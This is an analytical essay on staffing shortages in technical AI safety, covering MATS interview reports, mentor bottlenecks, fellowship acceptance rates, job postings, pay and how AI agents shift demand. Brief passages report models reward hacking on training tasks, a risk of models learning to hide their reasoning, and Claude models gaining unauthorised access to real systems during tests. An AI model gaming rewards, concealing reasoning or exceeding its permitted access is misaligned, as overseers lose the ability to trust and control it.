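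MATS replied that it had set out to describe the jobs and grants that existed, without claiming that they were the right ones. It amended a footnote to say that it saw few opportunities for theoretical work unconnected to current or foreseeable technology. It also changed the title to a narrower one that the interviews can support, and Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, published the report on its website as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

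MATS also argued, on practical grounds, that newcomers who want to develop original theories need mentors, money and eventually jobs, all of which were scarce, and that encouraging more people to try would not create more of them. MATS had supported several theoretical agendas and was looking for more experienced people to mentor in that area. The critics accepted that funders were a large part of the problem, but thought that an influential programme should press funders to change instead of adapting to what they currently paid for.

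A milder version of the objection was that adding Iterators would bring diminishing returns. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done the easiest experiments. The lead author replied that the backlog was much too large for this to matter yet. Each of the interviewees' agendas could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and money. The author also thought that a mixed team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than thirty Iterators.

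The comparison of teams was an opinion with no data behind it, though it fits the general idea of a bottleneck. The size of the backlog is a good answer to the worry about diminishing returns, but not to the critics who doubted the whole direction, because a long list of experiments shows only that there is plenty to do. Some defenders of empirical work gave those critics a better reply, pointing out that useful research often starts when somebody tries something simple, gets an unexpected result and follows it up. People who run many experiments may therefore discover important questions that no theorist would have thought of. Whether that is likely depends mainly on how closely today's language models resemble the systems people are worried about, which the two sides also disagreed about.

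The report is therefore good evidence about who could get a job in 2024, but weak evidence about who would do the most good. Somebody who trusted the main research agendas could assume that these were roughly the same people. Without that trust, they would have to judge for themselves what was missing, and few employers would pay them to work on it.

Even as a guide to jobs, the report was soon out of date. yams and colleagues warned that interviewees' predictions about future needs "didn't consistently point in the same direction". When one reader said the report had persuaded them to put more emphasis on finding and supporting Iterators, the reply was that today's teenagers would face a different job market. The lead author suggested treating the findings as a request to prioritise Iterators and Amplifiers "for at least a few months". The caution was justified. According to the 2026 review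 *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers in a later round of MATS interviews were more concerned about a lack of senior researchers.

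## 2025 and 2026: many junior researchers, few senior ones

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, to update its 2024 report. They worked at frontier labs, non-profits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman concluded that plenty of talented junior researchers were entering AI safety, but that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them.

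Teichman described his findings as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. He didn't publish how many interviewees held each view, so a statement about what "organisations" wanted could rest on twenty of them or on five. MATS also chose whom to interview, and it has a stake in the answers because it runs a fellowship and he found that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring.

Iterators, the fast experimenters sought in 2024, were still most in demand for technical research, and frontier labs had already asked for experienced ones in 2024. The two MATS reports therefore don't show employers switching from Iterators to senior people. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that the archetypes still made sense and the emphasis was shifting.

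Complaints about supervision had also come up earlier, at Google Brain in 2018 and in the 2019 survey of leaders. The bigger change was probably the increase in junior researchers. Research fellowships expected to train more than 2,000 people in 2026 alone.

### How a lack of supervisors keeps able juniors out

A senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well, so an organisation may have the money to hire more but nobody to supervise them.

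An invented laboratory shows what this does to hiring. It has three senior researchers, who can each spare 10 hours a week for supervision, and enough money for ten new people. A novice needs 5 hours of supervision a week and an experienced researcher needs 1. If the laboratory hires only novices, it can take six and must leave four posts empty. It could fill all ten posts with experienced researchers and have 20 hours to spare, or with five of each:

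supervision = 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30 hours

Each novice needs five times as much of the scarce attention as an experienced person, even if their salary is low. The laboratory might turn down a novice who would have done good work, because two or three experienced people could do more with the same attention. MATS Research called the result "hyper-selectivity". Employers looked for people who could set a research agenda, work on their own and contribute immediately.

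If a new hire who seemed to need 1 hour of supervision a week turns out to need 5, the laboratory loses 4 hours a week that it had planned to spend on others. Employers therefore want to know how independently a candidate can work, which is hard to tell from a paper because a supervisor may have suggested the question and spotted the mistakes. Teichman found that employers relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They had little use for ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

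This puts able people at a disadvantage if they have never worked with anyone the employer knows. Fellowships can help by giving juniors a well-known mentor who can later vouch for them. MATS proposed that mentors complete a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. That might make references easier to compare, but mentors who want their fellows to find jobs could inflate the evaluations. People without a fellowship would still have no such reference.

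Some interviewees thought that even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. The two groups seem to have wanted to measure different things, since four weeks is long enough to judge someone's code but not their choice of projects.

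Selecting this way also prolongs the shortage, because future supervisors can only come from the people who are junior now. An organisation that trains a novice for two years may lose them to a company that pays more, so each employer has reason to leave the training to others. If most do, few people gain the experience they all want to hire.

Some larger, well-established organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. They may have rejected juniors whom their staff were willing to supervise.

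The supply of mentors also seems larger than the interviews suggest. Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to mentor in one of MATS's summer programmes and that MATS had rejected about 80%. He estimated that 100 to 150 mentors had met its standard but not got a place, and said he had been recommending such people to other programmes. But in the same conversation he called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

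Both can be true, because mentoring a fellow lasts only a few months and MATS's staff share the work. A researcher who would happily mentor two people over a summer may not have time to supervise them as employees for years. But if well over a hundred suitable mentors were available, the hardest step for juniors was probably getting from a fellowship into a job, which more fellowships would not fix.

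### Where employers find senior people

Laboratories often recruit senior researchers from one another, so filling a vacancy at one leaves a vacancy at another. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had led safety research at OpenAI until 2024. A month later Anthropic lost Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research Team, who had led the study of sycophancy described earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reported that he suggested the company had drifted from its founding principles. These are only two cases, but when someone at that level leaves, the team also loses a person who could have supervised its junior researchers.

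Between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to company figures reported in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The number of juniors may still have risen, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff had also tripled, from 100 to 300, say, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42.

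These figures fit Teichman's account only loosely, because they cover every technical department and Anthropic attributes the change to its AI agents, without mentioning a lack of supervisors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) noted that some outside researchers have questioned the company's motives for publishing the figures. But managers at Anthropic seem to want some of the same qualities that Teichman's interviewees want. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* reports that they increasingly assess applicants on judgement and commitment instead of specialised skills.

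### Research and implementation as separate jobs

The senior people that most technical organisations described to Teichman had to choose their own research questions, so they were effectively scientists, whatever their title. Frontier labs also needed senior engineers, for a different kind of work. MATS Research distinguished research roles at these companies, in which people test new ideas about safety, from implementation roles, in which they turn those ideas into changes to production systems. A change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers can also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right, and the people implementing the change have to prevent that.

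Anthropic's 2026 repairs to its training systems give an idea of what this involves. Its models practise on a large collection of tasks and earn a reward for completing each one. Researchers have known for years that models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid in case this teaches a model to hide what it is thinking. The company traced the mistake to several misconfigurations, and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

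In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software, and every task and reward now had to follow an agreed specification. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or faulty set-up, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Not rewarding a model for cheating was a simple aim, but it was difficult to achieve across a system that many teams used and constantly added to.

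Outsiders can hardly practise this because they lack access to a frontier lab's production systems. It also takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. The labs therefore filled most implementation roles with engineers they already employed, who knew the code and the company's standards. Former fellows had a better chance of a research role, particularly if they specialised in an area such as evaluating language models.

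There are exceptions. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Anthropic's safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse, invited applications from people with a strong machine learning background at several levels of seniority and didn't require experience of safety work. In July 2026, Anthropic was also hiring 32 safety and security specialists, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Internal recruitment also extends beyond engineering. When Anthropic set up an institute in March 2026 to study AI's effects on society, most of its roughly 30 members came from three of the company's existing research groups, although The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* also named senior recruits from outside.

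All this complicates the claim that engineers are scarce. When Andy Jones made it in 2021, Anthropic was tiny and had to look outside for nearly every engineer it needed. By the end of 2025 it had roughly 2,300 employees, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). A company of that size can advertise few posts for safety engineers even when it urgently needs them, because it can move engineers from its product teams. How many it moves depends on what product work its leaders are willing to delay. A non-profit with ten staff has no other engineers to move, so it is still in the position Jones described.

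The skills Jones wanted remained hard to find among newcomers. Teichman's interviewees said candidates needed to be better at navigating large production codebases, understanding existing systems quickly and coordinating with other teams. They also wanted people who could tell when code had to last and when a rough version was enough. MATS suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would submit pull requests, as Jones had recommended to engineers four years earlier.

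### Anthropic moves its own staff

A large company can move many people to different work, as Anthropic did in 2026. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers who had been training new models moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic published these details on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but the moves were part of an effort that began in early April, before the company investigated those tests.

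The security team had started the effort because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous AI agents than the existing controls could handle. The moves were temporary. Members returned to their old work once their team met strict criteria, which most teams had done by early summer.

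The 150 engineers were about 6.5% of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2025, and a smaller share by April if the company had kept growing. Much of the work would have been familiar to any experienced engineer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify one another's identity and retired old infrastructure. The episode shows that Anthropic could staff a large amount of safety-related engineering without first having to recruit. But these jobs require little knowledge of alignment, so the company may still have had too few engineers to build and run alignment experiments.

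The extra engineers also did not protect Anthropic where it turned out to be most exposed. The company admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The tests that went wrong took place in an environment run by an outside organisation, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Fixing that setting takes very little engineering time, but someone has to think to check it.

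On 30 November Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

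These moves are more directly relevant to the shortage Teichman described, because they brought senior people into alignment work as well as security. A small organisation can't solve its problem this way. If Leike was right in 2018 that machine learning researchers already have the skills for safety research, many of the new arrivals could soon be useful. But they would still have to learn which safety questions were worth asking, and at first they would need help from experienced safety researchers, who already had little time to spare.

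In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards rules that he wanted governments to adopt. He had a political reason to publicise them, as Jones had a recruiter's reason to publicise a shortage. But delaying its next model hurts the company, so the delay is better evidence of what Anthropic thought it lacked than a statement alone would be.

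### The case that generalists and managers are scarcer

Some people in the field think the hardest jobs to fill are now those for generalists, not researchers. By generalists they mean programme managers, heads of operations, chiefs of staff, recruiters and founders. Many also include research managers, who look after researchers and their projects but may not do research themselves.

The organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month training programme for such people, made this case in April 2026. They had run talent programmes for two years and talked to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. In their experience, a research vacancy attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only 0 to 5 met the core requirements. They thought a few hundred people did this kind of work in AI safety, compared with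 a few thousand researchers. Juniors who might have made good managers went into research instead, because it had far more fellowships and a clearer path from a fellowship to a job.

If these numbers are typical, they are strong evidence of a shortage, because they count only qualified applicants. But they are estimates based on experience and anecdotes, and the organisers were recruiting for a programme meant to fix the problem. The numbers also depend on the definition of "qualified", whose core requirements were general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a meaningful knowledge of AI safety. Employers who didn't require knowledge of AI safety would have many more candidates. The organisers replied that this works when hiring for finance or law, but that a programme manager who doesn't know the field will miss its best opportunities. They claimed only that generalists are harder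 to find than researchers, not that they do more good.

Other evidence is thinner. Two people trying to move into AI safety from careers in business and technology approached about 20 organisations and based their first findings on eight interviews. These included one written reply and a second conversation with the same person, so they heard from at most seven people. Most of them worked in governance or field-building, and few in technical research. The pair acknowledged these limits, and that their own difficulty entering the field made them more likely to see a gap.

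The seven agreed most about how people get hired, usually through a personal connection. They disagreed about how serious the shortage was. One, who matched candidates to jobs, said about half of the roles they filled each year were in operations or close to it. The leader of a small research organisation said finding operations staff was not among its main problems, because it had recently found the person it needed through a referral. Several said the field had plenty of motivated juniors but lacked people with years of experience in management, government or communications. Teichman heard the same complaint about researchers.

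Kidd also thinks the field neglects these roles. He told Into AI Safety that the easiest improvement was to develop more Amplifiers, and that relatively few MATS alumni had taken such jobs. He based this partly on MATS's 2024 interviews, so his opinion is not independent of that report.

A shortage of this kind can also end quickly, as the fall in demand for operations staff between the 2018 and 2019 surveys suggests. Some people interviewed in 2026 expected the field to attract more experienced staff naturally as it grew. Others thought that hiring through friends would keep outsiders away however large the field became. One organisation hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety but learned enough within weeks to greatly improve how it ran. If that is common, employers could ease much of the shortage by hiring from outside the field.

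This may be less common for research managers. One interviewee argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. Another thought seniority mattered more, because people could pick up the context in weeks. This disagreement matters for Teichman's findings too, since a research manager who can take over part of a senior researcher's supervision makes room for more juniors.

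How much a research manager helps depends on how much of the supervision they can take over. In the invented laboratory, three senior researchers have 30 hours a week for supervision, enough for six novices at 5 hours each. Suppose a manager can take over 3 of each novice's 5 hours, by helping them plan their work, get unstuck and write up their results. The senior researchers then need to spend only 2 hours on each novice, judging questions and checking conclusions. Ten novices would take 20 hours of the senior researchers' time and 30 of the manager's, so the laboratory could fill all ten posts. But if the manager can take over only 1 hour in 5, each novice still needs 4 hours from a senior researcher, and the laboratory could take on just one more novice. A laboratory could find out how much supervision it can hand over by asking its senior researchers to record, for a month or so, what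 their juniors needed them for.

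## What vacancies, applications and pay show

Hiring managers told Teichman in late 2025 that AI safety has more able juniors than it can employ. Consistent with this, the best estimates suggest that far more people finish fellowships each year than employers have new jobs for, though nobody knows the number of jobs very precisely.

### How many people work in technical AI safety

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its author searched for organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The count found 68 active technical organisations with about 620 people. The same author had estimated about 300 in 2022, so the technical workforce seems to have doubled in three years, growing by about 27% a year. A curve fitted to all the years since 2010 gives 21% a year.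 Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks.

The technical figure is probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that about 18 people did technical work there, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The list has 40 people for Anthropic, but in late 2026 the company was moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and related work at once, about a sixth of the 2025 total. At least one error raises the figure, because the list includes Apart Research, which organises hackathons, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

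The list sorts people by subject, such as interpretability or evaluations, not by job, so it can't show how many are scientists and how many are engineers, or which group is growing faster.

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's staffing needs in spring 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) takes her review as a sign that junior researchers are the people the field is least likely to lack. If a workforce of 620 grows by 21 to 27% in a year, employers add about 130 to 170 technical posts, or one for every 12 to 19 new fellowship graduates. Even if the field were three times as large, there would be about 4 to 6 graduates for each new post.

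These ratios exaggerate the competition somewhat, because employers also replace people who leave, some fellows are still students, and anyone who completes two programmes counts twice. The figures don't fit together well either. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that season's programme had 120 fellows. At the same rate, 96 of them would work on AI safety, which is more than half of the growth estimated for the entire field. Either the workforce count is much too low or many alumni who work on AI safety are in positions that it leaves out, such as PhDs.

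Juniors seem to be in large supply, but the total doesn't separate future scientists from future engineers, so it can't show which are harder to recruit.

### Why 33 applications are not 33 people

Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The figure came from research she had not yet published, so outsiders couldn't see which programmes it covered or how she had counted applicants.

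MATS reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate rises to about 7% if people who dropped out before the last stage are excluded, so two equally competitive programmes could publish quite different rates depending on whether they count these people. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%.

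An acceptance rate of 3% means about 33 applications for every place, but fewer than 33 people may be competing for each one, because most applicants may be applying to more than one fellowship. Suppose ten fellowships each receive 1,000 applications for 30 places, so each accepts 3%. Together they receive 10,000 applications for 300 places. If everyone applies to five of the ten, there are only 2,000 applicants, or fewer than 7 per place. Provided nobody takes two places, 15% of them will get in somewhere.

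Applying to several programmes is common, partly because later applications take less work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and 3 on a work test, without getting an offer. But yeedrag advised others to put real effort into MATS's general application, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can mostly paste in the same answers.

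People also apply again after being turned down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters that its author and colleagues had received from more than 20 organisations, almost all of which encouraged them to reapply. Someone rejected from MATS's summer programme could apply again for the autumn one, which ran from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026), and so account for two applications in the year's total.

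Żurek noticed that many fellowships nevertheless admit fewer people than they have room for. Their staff evidently don't consider most applicants good enough, though they may also be overlooking some who are, because a programme with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. So acceptance rates can be low even when suitable people are scarce, and a low rate alone doesn't show whether the shortage is of scientists or engineers.

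### What mentors looked for

Counting the applicants whom somebody wanted to take on is more informative. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS used language models to screen applications and score the ones that passed. The final stage had 804 applicants, and mentors reviewed those who had applied to work with them. They ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

MATS therefore had 17 applicants for every offer, but only 1.5 whom a mentor had ranked. Probably more than 189 applicants were suitable, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten candidates. Some of the 1,399 people who never reached a mentor might also have done well. Even so, competition among the applicants mentors wanted was much milder than the 5.7% acceptance rate suggests.

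MATS also examined which skills mentors seemed to value. In the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants selected, language models scored applicants on five qualities, and MATS chose the weight of each by judgement. MATS then fitted a statistical model to 480 finalists, 65 of whom mentors had ranked, to find the weights that best predicted the mentors' choices (*Are the composite weights right?*, 2026).

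| Quality | Weight MATS had chosen | Weight that best predicted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |

Research skills helped fellowship applicants most, while a high score for machine learning engineering didn't help at all. A high engineering score should have helped if mentors had struggled to find good engineers, so this is some evidence that research ability is scarcer than engineering ability among applicants.

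But the evidence is weak. Machine learning engineering had counted towards the score that decided who reached the mentors, so that score had probably already screened out many of the weakest engineers. The skill also overlaps with software engineering and mathematics, which makes their effects hard to separate in a model. Neither set of weights predicted the mentors' choices very well. In pairs of one finalist whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had, the original weights gave the ranked finalist the higher score about 67% of the time and the new weights about 71%. The margins of error overlap, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

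Mentors in different subjects also wanted different people. In a wider analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors highly valued mathematics and research skills, while mentors who worked on controlling and overseeing AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. An average over the whole programme can therefore hide a shortage of engineers in one subject.

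The same analysis raises doubts about how well anyone can identify a "qualified" applicant. Scores on a standard programming test predicted who got into MATS, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Programming may still matter, because people who did badly on the test were less likely to be admitted and rated. But all the information in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. An employer who reports few qualified applicants may be relying on signs that don't predict performance well.

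One MATS finding does support what employers told Teichman about recommendations. References from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference.

### Vacancies by skill

Job adverts give a broader picture of demand than fellowship data, which mostly describe juniors. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analyses the AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff label each posting with the main skills it requires, and a posting can have more than one label.

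Of the 645 posts at AI companies, 48.7% required information security skills, 39.2% software engineering and 37.1% research. Neither a typical research scientist nor a typical research engineer has information security skills, the most common requirement. The percentages partly reflect 80,000 Hours' choice to list large AI companies' posts in safety, policy and security but leave out most ordinary product jobs, so they don't describe these companies' hiring as a whole. Still, the demand for security staff is consistent with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to move product engineers into security work.

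The labels for research and software engineering come closest to separating the two roles.

| Employer | All posts | Research | Software engineering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 239 | 253 | 111 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 117 | 71 | 45 |
| All employers on the board | 3,654 | 1,571 | 758 | 362 |

AI companies had 111 posts that required both research and software engineering, which sound like jobs for research engineers. Another 128 required research but not software engineering, and these sound more like jobs for research scientists. The numbers are too close to suggest that the companies were looking for many more of one than the other. They also had 142 posts that required software engineering but not research. Many of those were probably in security, because 129 of all the software engineering posts, with or without research, also required information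 security skills.

At the AI Security Institute, 72 posts required research without software engineering and 45 required both, so it seems to have wanted more research scientists than research engineers. Across the whole job board the gap is much wider, at 1,209 posts to 362, but 414 of the research posts were also labelled as policy, and many others may not have involved running experiments.

Even these comparisons are doubtful, because an advert covering both roles could reasonably get both labels even if the company then hired a scientist. The board also labels only the most important skills, so an advert for a scientist who does some programming may lack the software label.

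The number of adverts is also a poor guide to the number of jobs. The 2025 workforce count lists 75 people at the AI Security Institute, including governance staff, yet the institute had 215 adverts on the board in three years. It may have advertised some jobs repeatedly, lost staff or had more people than the count recorded. Żurek couldn't tell how often one job appeared twice or one advert led to several hires, but doubted that this had much effect on her results.

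She also combined all three years, so her percentages can't show whether demand shifted towards engineers or scientists over that time. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 28 open posts in safety, policy and security at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, but it didn't divide them by role.

Adverts offer a rough check on the claim that senior people are scarce, and at first sight they contradict it. 80,000 Hours' earlier analysis of 2023 and 2024, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, found that most posts were for people with one to nine years' experience, and that the number of these posts had also grown the most. In Żurek's data, only 8.6% of the 349 posts with titles such as "Head" or "Director" required research skills, and 2.9% software engineering.

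However, 80,000 Hours often heard from employers who would love to hire people with many years of experience but might not advertise for them. They may approach such people directly or wait for a suitable person to turn up. Żurek likewise expected her data to miss many senior posts. Her search for leadership titles would also miss a senior research scientist who supervises five people but has no such title. So the small number of adverts doesn't show that employers have enough senior researchers.

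Employers don't always ask for a decade of experience. Conor Barnes reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that applicants often needed only initiative and a willingness to learn, which is more encouraging than what Teichman heard. Barnes was writing for newsletter readers who might be put off applying, and he was describing the whole field rather than research teams with nobody free to supervise a beginner. An employer can also hire juniors regularly and still find senior people much harder to get.

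### How many people apply, and how long jobs stay open

*New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who led organisations or worked in recruitment. Hiring managers described receiving hundreds of applications for a single post, and one organisation had 670 for a special projects position, but posts could still stay empty for months.

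These numbers could mean that almost none of the applicants were any good, but employers' experiences varied. Recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the jobs listed on their own CVs, and some candidates had apparently used AI to tailor their CVs to the advert. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. But another hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to go straight to the next stage.

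Employers' caution can also keep a job open when good candidates are available. Some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. That process would have kept the post open for eight months even if the best candidate had applied on the first day, so not all of that time is evidence of a shortage.

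Most of these accounts concern operations, policy, communications and similar work, so they don't show whether scientists or engineers are harder to find. The Generator Residency's organisers estimated that a research vacancy attracted dozens of qualified applicants, but didn't distinguish between the two roles.

An employer that advertises the roles separately could make the comparison quite easily. FAR.AI, for example, could compare how many applicants for each role pass its programming test, how many do well in the paid trial, and how long each role takes to fill. It would have to interpret the results with some care, because an engineer who fails the test is probably unsuitable, while a scientist who does slightly worse might make up for it with good ideas.

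### Pay

The most useful pay comparison would be between a scientist and an engineer at the same employer and level. Such a pair is hard to find, as Anthropic's adverts show.

Anthropic's joint alignment advert has a single pay band for research scientists and research engineers, with a maximum of $340,000. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering research engineers in its Safeguards Labs team $350,000 to $850,000, so even the lowest salary there was above the joint advert's maximum.

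This may reflect pay for seniority or independence more than a premium for engineering. These engineers choose their own projects, as scientists traditionally do. The wider band also seems to cover several levels of seniority, because the experience Anthropic requires depends on the level of the hire. Without a scientist's post on the same team for comparison, there is no way to separate these explanations.

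Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, comes closer to having a matching pair of engineer and researcher posts. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Machine Learning Engineer* listing gives a salary of $160,000 to $257,000. It links to a machine learning researcher post at the same company, but shows no salary beside the link. Comparing the two would require knowing the researcher's pay and whether Gray Swan was hiring at the same level for both.

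Base salaries also leave out shares. Anthropic's packages include equity, but its adverts don't specify how much. Suppose a company pays a scientist a base salary of $340,000 plus shares worth $100,000 a year, and an engineer $320,000 plus shares worth $200,000. The scientist's advertised salary is about 6% higher, but the engineer earns 18% more in total. If the company's value then doubles, that gap grows to 33%, although neither role has become harder to fill.

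Pay is also harder to interpret because teams that work on making AI more capable want many of the same people, particularly engineers who can train large models. If those teams raise their offers, a safety team may have to match them to keep its engineers, even if it already has all the engineers it needs. High pay for engineers would then show that they are scarce in the AI industry generally, but not necessarily in safety research. Scientists who can lead machine learning projects could also join those teams, but scientists who specialise in a question that only safety researchers care about have fewer alternatives.

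A non-profit that can't match those offers may struggle to recruit because plenty of engineers would like the job at $300,000 but not at $150,000. The non-profit would experience this as a shortage of engineers, although it actually lacked money. The size of the problem also depends on how many good engineers would accept the lower salary to work on safety. To find out, a non-profit could ask engineers who turned down its offers where they went instead and what would have changed their minds.

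## How AI that writes code and runs experiments changes demand for each role

By 2026, a non-profit that couldn't afford another engineer could give some of the work to AI agents. These are programs, built on language models, that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. People in the field disagree about how agents will affect demand for scientists and engineers.

Many expect agents to take over engineering first, leaving research taste scarce. An agent can find out within minutes whether its code runs, and developers can use that feedback to train better models, but judging whether a research question was a good choice takes longer. If experiments become much easier to build and run, laboratories will need fewer people to run them and more who can tell which ones are worth running.

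Others expect good engineers to become more valuable. Somebody has to divide the work among AI agents, notice when their code is badly designed and take responsibility for the result. An engineer who can do this for ten agents at once produces far more than before, so employers may compete harder for senior engineers even as they stop hiring junior ones.

AI might also automate research, and demand for both roles would then fall. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggest in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that research taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. All three views could be right at different times, since agents might take over junior engineering work this year and much of the scientists' work some years later.

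### What employers expected at the end of 2025

The hiring managers and research leads who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 thought that within two to five years organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They expected to put more value on research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. In 2024, few employers had wanted to hire Connectors, the conceptual thinkers who start new agendas, but most of the technical organisations now expected them to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the day-to-day experimenting.

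Frontier labs still wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly. But MATS Research told a reader that the labs admitted AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The labs were now looking for people between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

Interviewees also said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they could recognize and correct an agent's bad designs. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote and built up tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite.

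These people see every day how the work is changing, so their expectations deserve some weight. But most of them led teams or organisations, and they were predicting that skills like their own would become more valuable. Employers interviewed in 2024 had also made conflicting forecasts.

### Why faster engineers may not mean more research

The invented laboratory from the first section shows how agents could change which role is scarce. Suppose it has hired the third engineer it needed. Its two scientists design 6 experiments a month and its three engineers run 6. AI agents then double what each engineer can run, from 2 experiments to 4:

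output = min(2 × 3, 3 × 4) = min(6, 12) = 6

The engineers could now run 12 experiments, but they have only 6 designs, so the laboratory completes no more than before. Two engineers would be enough to run all 6. A third scientist, who would have added nothing when engineers were scarce, would now raise output to 9 experiments.

That assumes somebody can check all 9. Checking an experiment means looking for mistakes in the code, making sure that it measured the right thing and deciding whether the results support the conclusion. If the laboratory's senior staff have time to check only 7 experiments a month, checking becomes a third limit:

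output = min(9, 12, 7) = 7

The third scientist now adds 1 experiment instead of 3, and a fourth would add none. The laboratory should next hire someone who can check work done by other people or by an agent, whatever that person's job title.

Engineers would not necessarily lose their jobs. Funders might respond to cheaper experiments by paying for four scientists and enough people to check 12 experiments, and all three engineers would be busy again. So demand for engineers depends partly on how many more experiments laboratories want once each one costs less.

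### How much of the engineering agents already do

Most of the evidence about frontier labs comes from the labs themselves, which sell coding agents and benefit when people believe agents are useful. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

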